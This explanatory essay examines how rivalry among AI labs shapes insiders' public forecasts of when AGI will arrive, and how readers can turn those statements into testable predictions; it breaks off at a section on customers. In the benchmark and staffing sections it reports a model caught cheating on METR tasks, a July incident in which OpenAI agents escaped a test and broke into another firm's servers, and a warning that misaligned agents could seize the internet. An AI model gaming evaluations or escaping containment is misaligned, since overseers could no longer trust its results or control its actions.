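# How competition between AI labs shapes what insiders say about timelines, and how to weigh their forecasts

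## Who AI insiders are and what their forecasts contain

An AI insider is someone who works for, leads or has recently left one of the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Insiders often say in public when they expect AI to reach some level of ability, and people in the field call these expectations timelines. Governments and investors pay attention because insiders know things about the technology that outsiders do not. But insiders also compete for money, staff, customers and political favor, and what they say about timelines can help or hurt them in that competition.

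Most timelines forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though speakers define it differently. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks.

Lab leaders tend to expect advanced AI sooner than other experts do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists leaders of the top labs among the forecasters who place AGI one to four years away. The latest large expert survey available for the report, from 2023, gave a middle estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The survey is old for this field, but its age alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly two decades.

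### Kinds of insider statement

Interviews with chief executives reach the widest audience but are among the hardest statements to interpret, because the speaker improvises and a headline writer then shortens what was said. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 no models could do things people cannot. Fortune reported the remark under a firmer headline, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It ran the story in September 2025 and again in June 2026, when the forecast was nine months old.

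Remarks at product launches need even more care. Before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He offered no test that could prove him wrong. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, read these remarks as marketing.

In an essay, an executive can explain the conditions and reasons behind a forecast, but essays usually also argue for something. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tied his forecast to scaling laws, the regular way models improve as developers use more computing power. Anthropic published the essay alongside a legislative proposal, and the essay's short timeline is a premise of its case for acting quickly.

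Official company positions have to satisfy more people and tend to be vaguer. Anthropic has warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. According to Scientific American, the company said this was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called on labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Readers can infer from either statement that the company thinks a major change is near, but not when the company expects it.

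Researchers at the labs also post on social media and personal blogs. They are closer to the experiments than executives are and have less say over the company's message. But they may see only one part of the work, may own shares, and know that their managers can read what they write.

People answering anonymous surveys have no public audience. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite went to thousands of published AI researchers, many of them outside the leading labs, so it is only partly evidence about insiders. The answers depended greatly on what was asked and how. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Framing the question differently shifted answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

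Former employees no longer answer to the company, but their knowledge goes out of date and they acquire new interests. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025, argues that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never reach humanlike intelligence. He also runs a start-up building an alternative, as Kahn noted in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said in September 2026 that superintelligence might still be five to ten years away, according to 程's Chinese round-up of forecasts, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026).

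### What the lab leaders say as of late 2026

The table below lists recent statements from the four labs. Altman's comes from a podcast reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder and current chair of Google DeepMind, spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) summarizes the interview.

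| Lab and speaker | Date | Wording | Capability meant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" | Powerful AI | Amodei |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | December 6, 2026 | "we are on the eve of the singularity"; no date | AI-driven change that outruns people's ability to follow it | Stanciuc |
| OpenAI, Greg Brockman | September 2026 | "we are now in the AGI era" | AGI, without a definition | Siegler |
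| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | AGI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Kanchwala |
| xAI, Elon Musk | Posts collected in October 2026 | This year or next (paraphrase) | AI that surpasses the smartest human | 程 |

The rows describe different events. Brockman said AGI was already here a month before Hassabis said it was two to three years away, but the two could still agree completely about what GPT-6 Astra can do. Hassabis sets an unusually high bar for AGI. He has proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity. Musk's row is the weakest because it relies on a second-hand summary of several posts.

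Amodei's newer essays give no new date for powerful AI to replace his June forecast. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. He also worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. That forecast concerns a danger and should not be read as a date for powerful AI. The next section covers Anthropic's separate official prediction about early 2027.

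Hassabis has changed his AGI forecast the most in 2026, so anyone quoting it needs to give the month. In January, Kahn reported Hassabis's estimate as "five to 10 years". In April Hassabis called AGI within five years very likely, in June he said three to five years, and by October his estimate was two to three years, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026).

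### What insiders can see

Lab staff work with unreleased models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman has said that OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5, its flagship at the time, but lacked the infrastructure to release them. An outsider who judged the state of the art from released products at that point would have underestimated it.

Staff also see how training runs turn out, including disappointing runs that a company has no reason to announce, and they know what comes next. On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed work on its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, would start in January instead of November. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too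 Fast*, the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Until that day, outsiders predicting when the model would arrive knew neither the original schedule nor the change.

Computing power is easier to observe, up to a point. Anyone can find the 800-acre data center complex that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas. But Altman called it a small fraction of what the company is building, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the total will go to training new models rather than serving customers.

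Insiders also describe how their own labs use AI. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said some Anthropic engineers no longer write code themselves and only edit what the model produces, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that by the second quarter of the year, AI was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code and the typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. Code is an input to research, though, and a later section considers how far such figures translate into faster progress.

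An insider knows one lab well but little about its rivals. Even people in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, according to Sarma and colleagues. The Davos conversation between Amodei and Hassabis, who were both running leading labs at the time, shows what insiders can disagree about. Amodei expected models that are good at coding and AI research to speed up the development of the next models, and found it hard to see how the process could take more than a few years. Hassabis accepted the progress in coding but doubted that it would carry over so easily to other work. A computer can check code and mathematics quickly, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He also thought current systems still could not come up with good questions or theories of their own. The two men differed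 over how far success in one kind of work predicts success in another, which a lab's internal data cannot yet settle.

### Shading, selection and honest error

An insider's forecast can mislead in three ways. Shading occurs when a speaker says something other than what they believe because of what they could gain or lose. A selection effect biases a whole group because people who already held a certain view were more likely to join. An honest error is a mistaken forecast that the speaker believes. The people in the examples that follow are invented.

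Suppose Vera, an executive, privately gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2035 but tells investors to expect it by 2030 because her company needs money. She is shading her forecast by five years. Before a regulator, she might shade it the other way and say 2045. Readers can look for shading by working out what she gains from each audience, then comparing her words with what she says elsewhere and with what her company does. Shading is hard to prove because outsiders cannot inspect her beliefs. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine. He based this on Amodei's published posts, so it is a reasonable suspicion but not proof.

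Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within five years. Half of those 200 join AI labs because they want to be where AGI is built, but only one in 20 of the other 800 does. The labs end up with 100 people who expect AGI within five years and 40 who expect it later. So 71 percent of lab staff expect it within five years, compared with 20 percent of the whole field, even though nobody has lied or learned anything new. The remedy is to ask lab staff what they thought before they joined, and to compare them with similar people who went elsewhere.

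In practice, hiring and departures both sort people by conviction, although the available examples concern practices and technical bets more than dates. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. LeCun said his doubts about language models made him unpopular at Meta, and that the company's exclusive focus on them contributed to his leaving.

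Suppose an engineer finishes his coding three times faster with AI, concludes that his whole lab is moving three times faster, and forecasts AGI for 2028. He has overlooked that many experiments have to wait for chips, which AI does not deliver any sooner. He would give the same forecast to an investor, a regulator or his sister, so studying his incentives would not reveal the mistake. It is more useful to check his reasoning and how accurate his earlier forecasts were.

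A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others in place. An anonymous survey might get Vera's real view, but Tomas and the 140 lab employees would give the same answers as before. A broader sample corrects for who joined the labs but doesn't change what Vera tells investors. A record of past forecasts would show that Tomas's tend to be too early, but Vera's public record wouldn't separate her mistakes from her salesmanship. Real speakers can have all three problems at once.

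### What a forecast is

A complete forecast spreads probability over dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30 percent by the end of 2028, 42 percent by the end of 2029, 50 percent by the end of 2030 and 75 percent by the end of 2040. The remaining 25 percent covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The median is the end of 2030, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The most likely single year is 2028, with a 20 percent chance. If asked for one date, this forecaster could honestly say 2028, 2030 or, to be cautious, 2040.

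Speakers seldom make clear in public which of these they mean. Altman's "very surprised" describes a date by which he felt nearly sure, so his median for the same capability must have been earlier than 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez compared it with Amodei's belief that AI would beat people "in almost everything" by 2027 and judged Altman slightly less optimistic, but the two dates may be different points on two similar probability curves. In January 2026, Hassabis stood by a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which is a median, but Kahn also reported his range of five to ten years. Read literally, that range starts in 2031, so half of the probability falls before it.

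Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives 70 percent to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should occur. One event cannot show whether someone is calibrated, because a 70 percent forecast is compatible with either outcome, and AGI, on any given definition, arrives at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The practical substitute is to score insiders on smaller and nearer predictions.

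To learn from what an insider says, a listener needs a starting probability and a rule for changing it. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the event is coming than if it is not. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within three years, or odds of 1 to 4, and a lab's chief executive then announces that it will. The listener sees a 60 percent chance that the executive would say this if AGI were coming that soon, and a 40 percent chance if it were not, since the company is raising money and the executive has always been an optimist. The ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Multiplying the original odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or about 27 percent.

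If the executive would have made a false announcement only 10 percent of the time, the ratio would be 6 and the probability would rise to 60 percent. If someone makes the same announcement whatever happens, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 20 percent. Silence is also evidence. If the first executive, who had 60 and 40 percent chances of speaking, had declined to make the forecast, the ratio would have been 40 divided by 60, and the listener's probability would have dropped to about 14 percent.

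## Turning a public statement into a forecast that can be checked

Nobody can judge how much a statement should move them before settling what it predicts, and speakers rarely settle that themselves. A reader has to write the claim out in a form that events could contradict. The time to do this is before looking at how things turned out, since hindsight makes it tempting to pick whichever reading fits. The procedure has seven steps:

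1. Copy the exact words from a transcript or the original document, and note who said them, when and to whom.
2. Name the event. If the speaker's definition is vague, list what an AI would have to be able to do to satisfy it.
3. Fix the last date that still counts.
4. Estimate the probability the speaker meant. "Will" implies more than "expect", and "expect" implies more than "could".
5. Record any conditions, such as continued investment.
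6. Write down what would show the forecast false, and who would be in a position to know.
7. Work out what should happen earlier if the forecast is right.

Anthropic's official prediction about early 2027 is a good one to practice on. The company published two versions of it, and an outside researcher has publicly applied most of these steps to it.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In its advice for a national AI plan, sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic was firmer in the blog post announcing the submission, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This changed an earliest possible date into an expected one and narrowed 2027 to its first months. The post credited the prediction to Amodei's 2024 essay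 *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei was more cautious there. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take "much longer".

The submission also had a bolder line: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends in January 2029. Amodei gave a similar date that month in an interview transcribed as CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He expects AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in "two years, three years, maybe four years" and puts his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. If he meant 75 percent by March 2029, spreading that evenly over four years gives just under 40 percent by March 2027. He probably meant less, because two years was the early end of his range. The blog post therefore differs from the other two statements, and anyone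 who quotes Anthropic's timeline from it is using the company's strongest wording.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to make the prediction testable in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He read "we expect" as a probability of about 50 percent, while noting that Anthropic's weaker wordings might mean only 25 percent or so. He then asked what an AI that fitted Amodei's essay could automate. Besides Nobel-level ability, Amodei had described millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt concluded that such AI should be able to do:

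- all or nearly all AI research and development, without human help and at least as fast as people would have done it;
- all or nearly all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any given company or lab in most fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States.

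Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the submission sets a much lower bar than the essay, because it used the same summary in both, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It could still object that these tests suit the essay better, since the submission's list of properties does not mention millions of copies or superhuman speed and requires only an intellect "matching" a Nobel Prize winner's.

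Greenblatt allowed "early 2027" to run to the end of June. He would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the three kinds of work. Under that rule, if AI could take over AI research but not most office jobs, each side could claim to have been right. A reader can avoid this by deciding now which kind of work matters most. AI research is the sensible choice, because Greenblatt thought employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily. Outsiders might have to wait longer, since a lab could keep its strongest model to itself.

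Greenblatt put his own probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, mainly because the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete pointed to far less than full automation by the end of 2026. He also expected faster engineering to help less than people assume, since overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70 percent if AI made engineers ten times faster. He thought the last few skills that AI lacked could delay full automation for some time. He had some sympathy for the opposing argument that AI could barely do this kind of work 18 months earlier, so the trend might be too short to be reliable.

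Greenblatt gives a 94 percent chance that powerful AI will not arrive in time, and Anthropic gives 50 percent. If it does not arrive, the likelihood ratio will be about 1.9 in Greenblatt's favor, which would be mild evidence against Anthropic's judgment. If it does arrive, the ratio will be about 8 in Anthropic's favor, which would be strong evidence for its judgment.

### The milestones for 2026

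Waiting until July 2027 is of little use to someone who has to plan now. Anthropic gave no dates for intermediate steps toward powerful AI, so Greenblatt worked out his own. He started from AI 2027, a scenario that describes AI progress month by month and reaches roughly Anthropic's "powerful AI" in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 actual progress had reached only the scenario's June 2025 level. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he shortened every interval to about 60 percent of its length.

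The table compares his milestones with the evidence up to early December 2026. The speeds are for research engineers, compared with working without AI.

| Date | What the prediction implied | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes one-day engineering tasks; engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week tasks; engineers work almost 3 times as fast | Unclear |
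| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months; engineers work 5 times as fast | No clear evidence |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects whose results are easy to check | Largely met, months early |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | Open, but far off in September |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research and development | Open |
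| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Open |

The evidence for March comes mainly from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt guessed that the equivalent figure for work inside an AI company was about half of METR's, so an eight-hour day of engineering would correspond to a 16-hour time horizon. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. By that estimate, AI reached the required level in the month that Anthropic's prediction implied. Greenblatt's trend line didn't reach 16 hours until the end of 2026, nine months later. The estimate is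 rough, though, and METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Engineers' speed is harder to establish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Even half the reported gain would meet the March milestone, but not the June one. Greenblatt was skeptical. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a later post in which he wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold gain were real. A later section examines how accurate such estimates are.

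By June the measurements were no longer precise enough to settle the question. Two weeks of engineering is 80 hours, or 160 on METR's scale. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month, it caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any public model it had tested on the same setup. R&D World reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Only the last figure exceeds 160, and METR considered none of the three robust. Anthropic's own tests suggest strong performance on long tasks but include very few of them. According to the blog analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

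AI got better at huge software projects much faster than Greenblatt had expected. He had imagined an AI in late 2026 rebuilding the Rust compiler, the program that turns code written in the Rust programming language into something a computer can run. By early 2026 Claude had written a compiler for the C language almost entirely by itself. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes Greenblatt's own trials, in which AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large projects, though the quality of the code was low. These projects suit AI because it can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the software passes. Much AI research doesn't work that way, because an experiment may be expensive to run and somebody has to judge whether the idea was worth trying.

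The December milestone still looked distant in the autumn. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). That figure covers research as well as engineering, so it doesn't measure progress toward Greenblatt's milestone directly, but a lab close to automating all its engineering would probably have reported a higher share. The figure should become more useful over time because Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, noted that it came with three others meant to show the pace of AI development.

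Since November 2025, Greenblatt has nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to a bit below 30, with most of the change in February and March 2026. He admitted he had clearly been wrong about tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. He had expected AI to handle such tasks at about four times the length of METR's, but the factor seemed to be around 20 and might exceed 100. However, he found that AI's judgment was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

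Greenblatt has not restated the 6 percent, but he said in his original post how a fast first half of 2026 would change it. If by June AI was making engineers three times as fast and usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15 percent. So even a reader who trusts his reasoning and counts the June milestone as met should stay well below 50 percent.

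Anthropic's two-month delay in training its next model makes the date harder for Anthropic to meet, though another lab could still meet it. The submission based its forecast on "current research trajectories", and a lab that chooses to slow down has arguably departed from them. If powerful AI arrives late by only the length of such a delay, it would be unfair to treat the forecast as a complete failure. Anyone who wants to make that allowance should write it down before July.

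### The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Amodei did make one nearer-term prediction, and its deadline has passed. At the same Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, he said he thought that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it wrote "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

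The deadline was September 2025, but two other steps in the procedure are harder because Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. He was answering a question about employment, which suggests he meant programming in general. The count could include only merged code, which is code that becomes part of a company's shared codebase, or it could also include small scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

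Amodei later applied the forecast mainly to his own company. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with, and journalists reported this answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

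Greenblatt disputed the 90 percent claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, and around 90 percent on only a minority of teams. He put the company-wide share closer to 90 percent if every useful throwaway script counted. His evidence included private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. He concluded that Amodei's offhand remarks deserved little trust on such questions, but that precise claims in Anthropic's formal documents deserved more. He acknowledged that anyone who read the whole exchange with Benioff would get a nearly correct picture.

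Later figures still depend on what people count. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI did 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Four months later, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at "more than 80%", up from the low single digits before February 2025. The share had almost certainly not fallen; the two numbers probably measure different things. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, reported that Claude writes 90 percent of its own code.

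Amodei's prediction was wrong by a wide margin if it referred to code in general. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, AI was writing about 20 to 40 percent of the code at most other businesses, according to Fortune (2026). If the prediction referred only to merged code at Anthropic, it was too early. Anthropic would be unlikely to report "more than 80" percent if its share had already passed 90, so it probably crossed that threshold after May 2026, at least 14 months after Amodei forecast three to six months. Greenblatt's guess of nine to 15 months may have been slightly early too. Amodei's forecast was roughly on time only under the broadest way of counting.

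Still, Amodei had foreseen a very large change at his own company, and he was wrong mainly about its speed. Greenblatt treated the miss as modest evidence, estimating that he had beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, a likelihood ratio of slightly more than 2. Such differences add up over many forecasts, and a later section scores insiders that way.

### How a claim changes as people repeat it

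Qualifying words are the first thing lost when a statement is repeated. Days after the council event, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported that AI would soon write 90 percent of "all the code produced". The caption under Amodei's photograph stated that AI would write all code within a year, although Amodei had said "may". Anthropic also changed its own "could" to "will" between the submission and the blog post, so journalists are not always to blame.

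Definitions also change in less obvious ways. METR stresses that a time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone. Yet Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that METR had found Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. Amodei has been more careful in defining "powerful AI" and repeated his 2024 definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, so readers can compare his predicted dates directly.

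The group a forecast covers can shrink afterward, as it did when the 90 percent forecast became a claim about Anthropic. Readers can test the narrow version by asking how people would have reacted to it when the forecast was made. A prediction that one AI company would soon use AI for most of its programming would have been interesting, but few newspapers would have presented it as a warning to every software developer.

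Later accounts can also misstate a forecast's dates. In January 2026, Fortune gave the code forecast as six to nine months instead of three to six, which made it look less wrong. Speakers can also move a date without withdrawing the old one. That same month, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might come as soon as the next one to two years, according to a separate Fortune article (2026), and in June he again spoke of "a year or two". Each statement was reasonable when he made it, but a forecast that is always counted from the present never reaches a deadline. Converting each one to calendar dates avoids this. The January statement becomes January 2027 to January 2028, and the June statement becomes June 2027 to June 2028.

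Finally, a speaker can add a margin of error afterward. In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A two-year error is small for a 20-year forecast, but Anthropic made its forecast only two years ahead. The same margin would let powerful AI arrive as late as early 2029 without counting against that prediction.

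## Which way each audience pulls what a lab says

Once a forecast has a definition and a date, the next step is to work out whom the speaker was trying to persuade. A lab's leaders need different things from investors, recruits, customers, rivals, governments and the public. Whether an early or a late date helps them depends on which of these things they are trying to get.

A speaker can adjust a forecast to suit the audience without lying. The forecaster in the earlier example, who could honestly have named several dates for AGI, might tell investors 2028 and a regulator 2040.

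### Investors and lenders

Labs have the clearest reason to predict early AGI when they are speaking to investors. Barfield (2025) noted in *Startups and academics clash* that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy.

Suppose a lab will be worth $1 trillion if AGI arrives by 2030 and $50 billion if it does not. An investor who gives early AGI a 20 percent chance should value a 1 percent stake at $2.4 billion. If the chief executive persuades the investor that the chance is 30 percent, the stake becomes worth $3.35 billion, about 40 percent more, although the lab has built and sold nothing new.

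A bank that lends a lab $40 billion at fixed interest gets the same repayment whether AI progress is fast or slow. It cares more about whether the next few years' sales will cover the interest, and rapid progress might worry it if the loan is secured on chips that could soon be obsolete. Lenders therefore probably give labs less reason to predict early dates than shareholders do. This is inferred from how loans work, since what labs tell their lenders is mostly private.

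OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it announced in June 2026 that it had filed to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic ended its first day of trading on November 19 with a market value of $1.75 trillion, and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, described new pressure from shareholders to make the technology profitable. A listing also gives executives a reason to be cautious, because shareholders can sue if executives mislead them. A later section compares Anthropic's share-offering document with its public statements.

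### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major shareholder, once gave both companies a financial interest in when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the wording over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which left much room for legal dispute.

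In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would also have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

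Under these terms, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI came early and Microsoft if it came late. A remark in an interview did not trigger the clause, which required a formal declaration. But talk of AGI being close may have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position whenever the two companies renegotiated.

That incentive no longer exists. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the end of 2030, however far its technology had advanced by then. The percentage has not changed, but the payments have an overall limit. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and has stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. So when Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September, no payment to Microsoft depended on whether he was right.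 OpenAI made its older statements about AGI while the old contract terms were still in force, which matters when weighing them.

### Recruits and staff

Recruits also pull a lab toward giving earlier dates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies pursuing them. A company can exploit this by giving an early date, which appeals most to the people most likely to accept a job offer.

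Sounding responsible attracts recruits too. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates do. If he is right, a warning about AI can help Anthropic recruit even if it contains no date.

A warning can also drive staff away. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani. A chief executive who tells employees that dangerous AI is a year away must explain why they should keep building it, and so has a reason to describe a longer and calmer path.

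Ordinary employees have their own incentives, starting with their shares. Staff at a private lab can usually sell only when the company arranges it. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's shares now trade daily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that they rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on November 30. An employee with 10,000 shares would have gained about $73,000 on paper. Companies often bar staff from selling for some months after a listing, so employees may care about next spring's price as well as today's.

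One engineer's post about timelines will hardly move the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Owning shares probably affects what engineers say mainly by making good news about the company easier for them to believe, so any resulting errors would be honest.

Loyalty to a team pulls people toward the company's line, whether the company predicts fast or slow progress. A researcher who says publicly that the lab's main approach is stalling is also telling colleagues that their work is going badly, and may soon need their help. Saying that the lab is moving recklessly fast is just as awkward.

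Confidentiality agreements restrict evidence more than opinions. An employee may be free to post that AGI will arrive by 2029 but not to describe the training run that convinced them, so readers get a conclusion they cannot check. Non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, can outlast the job. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to accept such terms or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote AI 2027, left without signing. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Before that, a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI's claims might have agreed with them, or might have stayed quiet to avoid losing shares.

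Employees can also lose their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

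The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure advanced AI can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

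Outsiders cannot settle this dispute while OpenAI withholds the details, and it was not about timelines. The researchers feared that how the company talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety, and it could have done so whichever account is right. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information will be more careful about what they tell outsiders, including how fast the work is going.

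Employees are safer speaking out in large groups. Constantin mentions a July 2026 appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other labs, too many for any company to fire easily. But a joint letter has to use wording that everyone will sign, so it is weak evidence of what any one employee expects.

### Customers

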